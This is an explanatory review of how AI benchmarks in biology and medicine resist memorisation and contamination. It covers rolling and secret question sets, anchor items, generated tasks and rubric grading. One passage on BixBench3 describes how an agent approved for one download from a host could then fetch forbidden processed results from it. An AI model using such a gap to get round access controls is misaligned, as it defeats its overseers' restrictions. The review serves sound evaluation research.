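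## Adding new questions and keeping questions secret

Benchmark makers mainly protect a test from memorisation in two ways. They can keep adding questions from newly published material, which makes the test a rolling benchmark, or they can keep the questions secret. Each defence closes different routes to an answer:

| Route | New questions | Secret questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the question | Closed, until models train on the published questions | Closed, unless the questions leak |
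| Recall of the paper | Closed for models whose training ended before the finding became public | Open |
| Lookup of the paper | Open | Open |
| Lookup of a posted answer key | Open once the makers publish the questions | Closed, unless the questions leak |
| Inference and guessing | Open | Open |

Looking up answers can raise an agent's score substantially even when every question is new. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured this effect with SciConBench, a rolling benchmark based on Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on a medical question. An agent receives the review's question and has to reach the reviewers' conclusion from other sources. All 268 reviews in the experiment came out after the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508 out of 1 when it could open the review itself and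 0.337 when a filter hid it. Every system they tested both with and without the filter scored lower with it. The filter also blocked some harmless pages, so part of the drop may come from lost evidence.

### How DBench-Bio renews itself

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, describe DBench-Bio, a biology benchmark with a new set of questions every month and no human question writers. It works as follows:

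1. A program collects abstracts from journals in 12 fields, from biophysics to pharmacology. It uses only journals in the top quarter of their field by impact factor, and is meant to use only papers published after the release of the models under test.
2. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, turns each abstract into one question and a key consisting of a few short points. Its instructions are to ask about the main finding and leave out details such as numerical values.
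3. A language model rates each question from 1 to 5 for relevance to the field, clarity and how central it is to the paper. A question stays only if it gets at least 4 for relevance and 5 for the other two.
4. The tested models answer the questions, and a language model compares each answer with the key and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

The first two DBench-Bio sets covered December 2025 and January 2026. Yang and colleagues describe the scores as low for all models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models led in nearly every field, and every model did noticeably worse in mathematical and computational biology. Letting GPT-5 Mini search PubMed for papers from before the test month barely helped, although the model did better when it could alternate between reasoning and searching. All the models with reasoning switched on scored above 90% on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, so DBench-Bio leaves much more room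 for improvement.

Some of the low scores may be due to ambiguous questions. One question asks how brusatol, a plant compound, slows stomach cancer. The answer key describes a chain of events that starts with the breakdown of the enzyme P4HA2. A model answered that the compound probably suppresses NRF2, a protein that protects cells from oxidative damage, and Yang and colleagues list this as an error. But a drug can work in several ways, and the question doesn't specify which experiment it refers to, so both answers could be true.

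Three experts checked the automatic ratings on 100 questions. The language model's rating had an estimated 89–99% chance of being at least as good as a randomly chosen expert's for the three filtering criteria, and an estimated 86% chance for grading. This supports using a model as the rater, but the filtering criteria don't cover whether the finding is true or whether the question has only one correct answer.

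The dates are also less strict than the first step suggests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Flash a week later, so some of the December papers may be older than those models. The models' training cutoffs were probably earlier than their release dates, so this is a minor problem compared with earlier preprints of the papers.

### Questions written by machine

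Writing questions automatically makes it practical to renew a benchmark often. *LiveClin* is based on published reports of individual patients. Each report becomes a series of three to six multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from first examination to long-term treatment. For this benchmark, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared questions written by physicians with questions written by OpenAI's o3. They also counted trivial questions, defined as those that three older models all answered correctly.

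| Writer | Passed physicians' checks | Trivial questions | Cost per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 92.5% | 38.5% | $4,534 |
| o3 | 84.5% | 16.5% | $35 |
| o3, with a second copy as critic | 93.0% | 5.5% | $222 |

When paired with a critic, o3 made about as few mistakes as the physicians and wrote harder questions at a twentieth of the cost. Harder questions aren't necessarily deeper, since ambiguous options can also make a question hard. In over 80% of cases, Wang, Guo and colleagues attributed the added difficulty to clinically relevant features, such as the need to combine information from several stages of the illness.

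Checking questions is still expensive. The team replaces all of LiveClin every January and July, at an estimated $53,500 each time. Of that, $45,000 goes to quality checks, mostly by physicians, and $3,500 to writing the questions. DBench-Bio avoids this expense by leaving routine checks to a language model.

DBench-Bio's questions are also more likely to be shallow, because they come from abstracts and leave out details. LitQA2's writers instead looked for results that the abstract didn't mention. Reviews and news articles repeat a paper's main finding most often, so later models will probably learn it sooner than an obscure measurement. The main finding may also be easier to guess from earlier work.

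Language models that write benchmark questions make some mistakes that a specialist would be unlikely to make. SciConBench uses GPT-5 to turn the stated objectives of each Cochrane review into questions. One review aimed to assess stem cell injections for knee arthritis and to keep its own evidence up to date. GPT-5 combined the two aims, so the question also asked how a regularly updated review could help keep the evidence current. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found that 92 matched the review's objectives.

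A test may also favour the model that wrote it. The model might phrase questions in ways that are easy for it to interpret, or choose wrong options that it can recognise as wrong. If it also grades the answers, it might give higher scores to those written in its own style. The results so far don't settle whether this happens. On LiveClin, o3 was one of the two best models, along with GPT-5 from the same company, but both are strong models anyway. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote DBench-Bio's questions, and the GPT-5 models still beat it. A better experiment would have two models from different companies each write half of the questions. If each model did better on its own half than its results on the other half would predict, that would show bias.

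### How many new questions a benchmark needs

Suppose a benchmark adds 50 questions a month, and testers examine a model eight months after its training cutoff. They have 8 × 50 = 400 questions that are newer than the model's training data. If the model answers about half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/400) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. When testers compare the percentages of two such models, the margin on the difference is about 7 points. To halve these margins, the makers would have to write 200 questions a month.

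The window may be shorter than eight months. Wang, Guo and colleagues put the usual gap between the end of a model's data collection and its release at six to eight months, but *BioStudyBench* used papers from July to September to test models including one with a June 2026 cutoff. At 50 questions a month, a three-month window yields 150 questions and a margin of error of 8 points. If several models are to be compared on the same questions, the model with the latest cutoff determines the window for all of them.

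This is why a large rolling benchmark can yield a small test. At the start of 2026, SciConBench had 9,107 questions, but only the 268 used in the experiment, less than 3%, came from reviews published after every tested model's cutoff. Jung and colleagues estimate that 268 questions give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.037 between two models' scores. They can't add new questions any faster than Cochrane publishes reviews. The 268 reviews appeared over 11 months, or about 24 a month.

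### When the questions change

If the questions change, a higher score may mean the model is better or the questions are easier. For example, LiveClin tested nine models on cases from the first half of 2025, then on cases from July and from August. It scored each model by the share of cases in which the model answered every question correctly.

| Model | First half of 2025 | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
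| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 36.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 35.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 15.6% | 16.9% | 14.2% |

All nine models gained 1.3 or 1.4 points in July and lost 2.5 to 2.8 in August. The models had not changed, so the July cases were probably a little easier. The shifts are surprisingly uniform, since chance alone should have moved some models more than others. If a company had released a new model in July and compared its score with an older model's score on the first set, more than a point of the apparent progress could have come from easier questions.

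Changes of this size are too small to explain another LiveClin result. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases but nearly 10 points lower on cases published after its training cutoff. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a rolling benchmark based on online clinical discussions, also reports that the 38 models it covers scored lower on cases after the cutoff. Memorization of the older cases could explain both results. However, 45.0% was GPT-5's best result on older cases, so the comparison exaggerates the typical drop. Medical practice may also have changed since the model was trained.

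Some benchmarks replace their questions gradually. LiveBench, which tests general skills, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month and all of them in about six months, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores. Versions six months apart may therefore share no questions, although consecutive versions share most of theirs.

### Linking old and new versions

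Specialists in test design keep scores comparable across successive versions of a test by repeating some questions, called anchor items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends the same for AI. It notes that estimates of general ability from the two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, were not comparable, and suggests linking them through tasks common to both.

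The calculation relies on item response theory, which estimates the ability of whoever takes a test separately from the difficulty of its questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to AI graders, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

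Suppose model A takes last year's version of a test and model B takes this year's. Both versions contain the same 40 anchor questions, each with a difficulty of 0. A gets 20 of them right and B gets 29. On the questions that appear only in its own version, each model scores 50%, and those scores alone would suggest no progress.

1. A's score on the anchors is 50%, so its ability is 0.
2. B's score is 72.5%, so its ability is ln(0.725/0.275) ≈ 0.97.
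3. B answered only half of this year's new questions correctly, so their difficulty must also be about 0.97.
4. A would therefore have scored only about 1/(1 + e^0.97) ≈ 27% on them.

B is the better model, but the harder new questions keep its score from being higher. Forty anchors give only a rough estimate of its lead in ability, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04, which is almost nothing, to 1.9. With 400 anchors, the margin of error would shrink from about 0.93 to 0.3.

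Real anchor questions also differ in difficulty, and estimating the difficulty of each one takes answers from many models. Metabench, which selects informative questions from six benchmarks, used records from more than 5,000 language models, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). A new biology benchmark may have results from only one or two dozen models.

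Anchors also have to stay in use for years, which gives models more chances to train on them or their source papers. If B had memorised the answers to four anchors that it would otherwise have missed, its true ability would be ln(25/15) ≈ 0.51, about half the estimate. The error would also make the new questions look harder than they are, putting A's expected score on them at 27% instead of about 38%. Benchmark makers can look for anchors that suddenly become easier than the rest and replace them a few at a time, but this won't work if all the anchors leak together, because none will stand out.

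Another way to link versions is to run old models on the new questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that models, unlike people, can answer every question in a large collection, which makes the link more reliable than a small set of anchors would. SciConBench combines the two methods. Each month, its makers test the latest model from each of seven leading developers and three control models that stay the same, using a fixed core set and sets of questions from newly published reviews. If the controls do worse on a new set, that set is probably harder. If a new model beats the controls by more on the core set than on the new questions, it may have memorised some of the core. The controls must remain available for this to work, so open-weight models are the safest choice.

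### Ways to keep questions secret

Secrecy avoids the comparability problem, because makers can use the same questions for years. There are several degrees of it:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Users must log in or accept terms before downloading | Automatic collection by programs that gather web pages for training | Someone who has downloaded the questions posts them elsewhere |
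| The makers publish an encrypted file and its password | Training on readable text from the file | Someone posts a decrypted copy, or an agent that can run code decrypts the file |
| The questions are public but the key stays on the makers' server | Copying of the key | A developer has experts or a stronger model answer the questions |
| The makers keep both the questions and the key | Copying of either | A developer sees the questions when testers use its service |

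The first two arrangements mainly prevent accidental contamination. *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site that tracks model scores, describes benchmarks with restricted access as "still downloadable", so a developer can deliberately train on them.

Many benchmarks keep only some of their questions secret and use them to check for contamination in the rest. FutureHouse held back 20% of LAB-Bench, and Phan and colleagues keep a private set alongside the 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

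The check needs a large private set. Lab-Bench has about 490 private questions and 1,970 public ones, so at scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between private and public scores is about 5 points. For LitQA2 alone, with about 50 private questions, the margin is about 15 points, so a model could gain 10 points from memorised questions and the check would not reliably detect it.

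Even a large private question set can't show whether a model has trained on the source papers. If it has trained on the papers behind both the public and private questions, its score will rise on both sets, and the gap between them may stay at zero.

### What secrecy cannot protect

To test a commercial model, testers usually have to send the questions to its developer's computers. The testers keep the answer key, but a developer that stored the questions could pay specialists to answer them and then train its next model on the results. The testers can ask the developer not to keep the questions, but they can't easily verify that it has complied. A private test set is therefore fully secret from a developer only until testers first use it on one of that developer's models. Open-weight models avoid this problem because testers can run them on their own computers.

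A developer can also adapt a model to a test without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions and releasing the one with the highest score. LiveClin keeps a private leaderboard with new cases each month, partly to detect this.

Secrecy also makes wrong answer keys harder to find. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its keys were public. If the whole exam had been private, outsiders would have seen only that models scored poorly. The makers of a private test can give independent experts access under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else then has to trust those experts. Secrecy doesn't keep a test difficult either, since private tests seem to saturate about as fast as public ones.

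The source papers remain public. If the makers of a benchmark keep the ORV5 question secret, later models can still learn the answer from the paper. Average scores on the private set could therefore rise every year even if no questions leak.

Benchmark makers can block more routes to contamination by combining the two defences. They could write questions from recent papers, keep them secret while they are in use, and publish them with their answer keys when they retire them. Outsiders could then check the keys, but only after the scores had already influenced decisions. The anchor questions would have to stay secret longer than the others, so their keys would go unchecked longest.

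## Tasks whose answers are not in any paper

Even if a benchmark's questions are new or secret, the source paper is still public. A benchmark can avoid this problem by asking for something the paper doesn't contain. For example, its makers could give the model a cilia-measurement protocol with one step altered, or a file of measurements to analyse, instead of asking what happened to cilia without ORV5. Predicting an experiment's outcome also takes more than recall if the model hasn't seen the paper, but the paper still contains the answer.

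Such tasks make it harder for a model to answer from memory but rarely rule this out, because the model may remember the original protocol, the type of puzzle or the study behind the data. They also cost more to write, run and mark than short factual questions.

### Protocols with a planted error

ProtocolQA2, a set of 125 tasks in LABBench2, tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. Laurent and colleagues had experts take a laboratory protocol and introduce an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, that would clearly ruin the result. The model is given a description of the failure and has to identify the cause. It is told to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several changes and one could be right by luck.

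Many of the protocols come from public collections. A model that remembers the original, or finds it through web search, can compare it with the altered version and report the difference without understanding why it matters. To detect this, the makers could also change a harmless detail, such as the size of a tube. A model that only compared versions would find two differences and have to guess which one matters. Some of the experts also contributed unpublished protocols, so the makers could compare scores on published and unpublished ones.

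The answer key relies on the expert's judgement that the change would ruin the experiment, since Laurent and colleagues do not report running the altered protocols in a laboratory.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses only unpublished protocols. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used, and if a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. Each of the 52 protocols has three questions about something that went wrong. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other experts and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its reference point.

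The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio and its partners, has 322 questions with images about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This figure is low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get 22% of such questions right.

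Both tests draw on practical knowledge that scientists seldom publish, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. That data may still include the same techniques from forums, theses or equipment manuals.

### DNA sequences and database records

SeqQA2 contains 400 tasks on DNA and protein sequences. A biologist wrote 20 templates, and the makers expanded each into 20 tasks with different sequences or data. In one type of task, the model must provide primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of a stretch to be copied in the laboratory. Many primer pairs can work, so a program simulates the copying and checks whether the model's pair produces the right stretch.

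In CloningQA, the model plans how to insert a piece of DNA into a carrier molecule, from choosing the enzymes to the last laboratory step. It writes the plan in a simple formal language, and a program checks the parts and simulates the whole procedure.

Memorising a correct answer to one of these tasks helps little with another. But a model can become good at the tasks made from a template by training on others made from the same template. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a puzzle set, its accuracy also rose on the other half. For sequence tasks, some of the improvement from such training would be a useful skill, but it might not extend to sequence problems outside the 20 templates.

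DbQA2 instead consists of questions about obscure records in biological databases. To choose the databases, Laurent and colleagues used a language model to identify where the data in 1,000 recent preprints came from or was deposited. They then edited the list and added to it, ending with 43 sources. The answers are public, so the test depends on their being too obscure for a model to remember. They were obscure enough for GPT-5.2, which answered only five of 86 questions (5.8%) without tools in a June 2026 rerun of their benchmark.

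The same rerun included the version of SeqQA2 in which the model must fetch the sequences itself. Without tools, GPT-5.2 could only recall the sequences or guess, and it scored 11.5%. No-tool scores like these are a useful baseline for scores with tools, but every new model needs its own baseline. The answer keys in DbQA2 also need maintenance, because database records are corrected and reclassified.

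The leaderboard for Laurent and colleagues' benchmark gives these best average scores:

| Test | Tasks | Best model | Score | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA2 | 125 | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 9 points |
| DbQA2 | 86 | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3% | 11 points |
| SeqQA2 | 400 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 5 points |
| CloningQA | 14 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.7% | 25 points |

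These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do considerably better. The margin of error for SeqQA2 is also too small, because its calculation assumes that tasks from the same template are independent. If the correlation between such tasks were 0.3, the 400 tasks would provide about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the margin would be about 13 points.

A benchmark score can understate what a model can do even when the grading program makes no errors, because refusals count as failures. In the June rerun, GPT-5.2 solved four of the 14 cloning tasks, a raw score of 28.6%, but it declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds. It solved about half of the tasks it attempted.

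### Expert work marked by rubric

Programs can't check most of what scientists do. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives examples such as interpreting incomplete evidence, reconciling conflicting results and deciding what to do next. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues turned this kind of work into 750 tasks. They recruited 173 scientists with doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Each task has a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and the points for each item. About half the tasks come with files, such as images, sequences or data tables.

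A response passed a task if it earned at least 70% of the points. The best of the five models tested at release in June 2026 was GPT-Rosalind, which specialises in the life sciences. It passed 36.1% of the tasks and earned 57.6% of the points on average. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. Some may be very hard and others may have faulty rubrics, but the scores alone don't show which.

An example task in the paper gives an idea of how much a model could get from memory. The model receives data on gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to group the measured spots, identify the cell types and recommend targeted drugs. The rubric's points add up to 76:

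| What earns the points | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifying the tumour and other cell types in the data | 30 |
| Naming five possible drug targets | 15 |
| Giving correct figures for one of the targets | 6 |
| Recommending two particular targets and a drug for each | 22 |
| Noting why another type of treatment may work poorly | 3 |

A model that knew the current cancer drugs and happened to pick the right ones could earn 37 points, nearly half the total, without opening the data. It would still fail, because a pass requires 54. General knowledge is therefore less likely to inflate the pass rate than the average score. Running the test without the files would measure how many points models can get this way.

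Models could also browse the web without restriction. This is realistic, since scientists do too, but it lets a model find a paper that discusses the same evidence. The tasks require analysis and recommendations, so such a paper should usually supply only part of an answer.

### What rubrics cost

Experts had to write and check all 19,020 criteria in LifeSciBench's rubrics, about 25 per task. Each task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and its conclusions needed either a verifiable answer or agreement from at least 90% of the experts. A separate group of 453 experts then rated the tasks and agreed in 96.5% of cases that a task was scientifically well grounded, but that is easier to judge than whether every criterion is correct. If 2% of the criteria were wrong, about 40% of the tasks would contain at least one mistake. However, a single mistake would rarely change whether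 a response passed, because the average criterion is worth only about 4% of the points.

Marking errors matter more when a response is close to the pass mark. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria, a response must meet 18 of them (72%) to pass, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one. A response that meets exactly 18 would wrongly fail about 48% of the time, while one that meets 17 would wrongly pass about 16% of the time. The errors mostly lower scores here because the grader has more chances to overlook a met criterion than to credit an unmet one.

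The error rate may be higher than 5% for criteria that call for judgement, since even Dorm and Vesterbacka's experts often disagreed about whether an answer made a required claim. Averaging over 750 tasks removes much of the random error, but not any bias a language model has towards answers in its own style.

### Data with a known answer

Benchmark makers can avoid rubrics by asking for a number that they chose themselves. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) does this for analyses in genetics and drug research. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) describes GeneBench-Pro as 129 problems with simulated data that may contain errors. To estimate the target value, an agent has to make three to 13 statistical decisions, each depending on earlier ones. Li and Ho estimate that an expert without AI would need 10 to 40 hours per problem.

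In a problem about ORV5, for example, the makers might decide that cilia in simulated cells without the gene are 1.6 times as long as normal. They generate measurements with random variation, then mislabel enough normal cells as knockouts to make up 20% of the knockout group. An agent that averages the measurements as labelled gets a ratio of about 1.5, while one that notices and removes the mislabelled cells gets about 1.6. A model that answers "twice as long" because it remembers the ORV5 paper is wrong.

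Generating the data from a number the makers choose protects better against source exposure than a recent publication date does, because the number didn't exist before they chose it. If the problem leaks, they can choose a new number and generate the data again. A model could still learn the makers' habits, such as nearly always including a batch of mislabelled samples.

Simulated data also contain only the flaws that someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues write that the synthetic data and extensive checks in GeneBench, the set's predecessor, leave only one path to the correct result. That makes marking easy, but two careful statisticians can have good reasons to analyse the same real dataset differently.

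OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents the benchmark as a test of judgement, such as deciding whether a pattern reflects biology or noise. Because each decision depends on the previous ones, small differences in judgement have large effects on the score. An agent that gets each decision right 90% of the time would get all 13 right about 25% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time would do so about 51% of the time. A modest improvement in models could therefore quickly raise scores through much of the benchmark's range.

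### Repeating a published study

BixBench3 is harder to protect because its answers come from real papers. Koch and colleagues chose 20 studies in computational biology and gave agents the raw data, the research objective and instructions on which methods to use. Across the 20 studies, the agents must reproduce 138 artifacts, which are tables and other data files that the original scientists produced, such as counts of how often each gene was active or lists of genes whose activity changed.

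A program compares each artifact with the published version. For a table of numbers, the score is usually

artifact score = F1(rows) × F1(columns) × CCC

The two F1 scores measure how well the agent's rows and columns match the published ones, with penalties for missing and extra entries. CCC, the concordance correlation coefficient, measures how well the numbers agree:

CCC = 2*s*ₓᵧ/(*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (*m*ₓ − *m*ᵧ)²)

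where *s*ₓᵧ is the covariance between the two sets of numbers, *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are their variances, and *m*ₓ and *m*ᵧ are their means. Unlike ordinary correlation, it penalises a wrong scale. If all the agent's values were exactly double the published ones, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but CCC would be only 0.67 when the published mean equals the standard deviation. An artifact passes at 0.8 or above, and a task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass.

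Most tasks require far more detail than a model is likely to remember. Someone who had read the ORV5 paper might recall that cilia doubled in length, but not the length of each of 5,000 cilia. BioStudyBench, by contrast, tests for findings that models can often predict without any data.

Remembering a paper could help a model more with short artifacts, such as a list of affected biological pathways. The model could also recall settings that the instructions don't specify. The published tables are typically supplementary files of the papers, so a model trained on those files would have been trained on the answers.

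The dates offer little protection against this, because all 20 source papers appeared before the April 2026 cutoff of GPT-6 Astra. Sixteen are preprints posted between June 2025 and March 2026, and the other four date from 2021 to 2024. The dataset's public page, Edison Scientific's *BixBench3*, identifies every source paper, which helps other researchers check the tasks but also makes the papers easy to find.

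### Keeping the agent away from the paper

The agents in BixBench3 need the internet to install software and download reference data such as genomes, so Koch and colleagues restrict the agents' access instead of cutting it off. Agents can use approved software sites, but to reach any other address they must submit it with a reason. A language model then reviews the request, with instructions to refuse papers, abstracts, processed results and broad searches for terms specific to the study.

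This is stricter than a blocklist, but it may have a gap. When the language model approves a request, the system sometimes adds the whole host to the permitted list. One host it routinely approves is a US government file server that holds both reference genomes and processed results from published gene-activity studies, which the rules forbid. Unless another filter blocks those results, an agent permitted to download a genome could then download them too. Reviewers could check the network logs to see whether any agent did.

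Two further experiments would measure how much agents rely on memory. The simpler one is to run the agents without the raw data and count how many artifacts still pass. The other is to swap the labels of the normal and altered samples and recompute the answer key. An agent that works from the data should then report every change in the opposite direction. If an agent still reports the published direction, it is probably repeating the paper or its own expectations.

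### Scientific judgement or software skill

BixBench3 specifies the methods to use, because a valid alternative method could produce a table that doesn't match the expected one. It therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a plan, and much of that is software work. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether an agent can decide which analyses are worth doing.

Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh at release with a score of 0.406. In three tasks it used the wrong output format, such as different column names, and the program treated the columns as missing. When Koch and colleagues excluded those tasks for every model, it came second with 0.455, behind GPT 5.6 Sol at 0.458. A scientist could have corrected the column names in a minute, but an automated pipeline would have failed on them.

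File size also had a large effect. Models averaged 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 GB of raw data and 0.10 on larger ones. Each agent had 24 hours on a computer with 128 GB of memory. In the lowest-scoring runs, agents were especially likely to stop early or keep retrying the same failed command. Artifacts one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, those two steps away 44%, and those further away 24%, so difficulty did not rise steadily with the length of the analysis.

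The pass mark probably makes the scores understate how sound the science is. To set it, experts rated 25 artifacts, all made by one model, for how well they preserved the biological meaning of the originals. Those rated acceptable had a mean score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. Because this is an average, some acceptable artifacts almost certainly scored below it. A lower pass mark would accept more of these, but might also accept some bad ones. The published artifacts may also contain mistakes, so even a perfect analyst might not score 1.

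### Long tasks and small samples

An attempt at one BixBench3 task took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the most expensive attempt cost $525. At the average cost, one run through all 20 tasks costs about $860, and five runs to measure how much an agent's results vary would cost about $4,300. A large developer can afford that, but many university groups can't.

Edison Scientific's leaderboard for the benchmark, *BixBench3* (2026), lists ten models with scores between 0.460 and 0.523. Even if all 138 artifacts were independent, two models near 0.5 would have to differ by about 0.12 to be separated by score alone. Artifacts from the same task are not independent, because an early mistake can spoil later ones. The benchmark therefore already cannot separate the listed models by score, and the small number of tasks may be the main reason.

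Other tests of this kind have similarly limited precision. BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 wet-lab tasks released in November 2026, has a margin of error of about 10 points for a single model that scores near 50%. The margin for GeneBench-Pro, which has 129 problems, is about 9 points. LifeSciBench has a smaller margin of about 4 points, but achieving that took 173 writers.

Benchmark makers can get more information from the same number of long tasks by grading intermediate steps, as BixBench3 does, and by comparing models task by task. They could also publish the continuous artifact scores alongside the pass rates, since a table that scores 0.79 is much better than an empty file but both count as failures.

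### How quickly scores have risen

Original tasks may not stay difficult. BixBench, a 2025 benchmark from the same group as BixBench3, required agents to explore datasets and run code for shorter data analyses. By June 2026, Liu and colleagues described it as mostly saturated. GeneBench-Pro followed GeneBench within the same year and has harder problems.

LABBench2 may be following the same course. It came out in February 2026, and the best average on its own leaderboard is 60.9%, for GPT-5.2 with tools. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported overall scores of 82.1% for that model, 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. The August scores may reflect different settings or a different way of averaging, so the true rise could be much smaller than 21 points. The three models are also only 2 points apart, and if their scores cover all 1,912 tasks, chance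 alone could explain a gap of up to about 2.5 points. Scores for the separate parts would indicate whether cloning and database questions are still hard or whether models have improved at everything.

On BixBench3, the best score rose from 0.480 in late August to 0.523 in mid-October 2026. A difference that small on so few artifacts could be due to chance, and seven weeks is too short to establish a trend. The cost of reaching a given score may be changing faster. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.470 for $13 a task in September, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 scored for $53 a task in August.

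When scores do approach the maximum, generated tasks are easier to replace with harder ones. SeqQA2 could add templates with longer sequences or more steps, and GeneBench-Pro could simulate subtler errors, without waiting for new papers. BixBench3 would need new studies with usable raw data, and every task would have to be built again.
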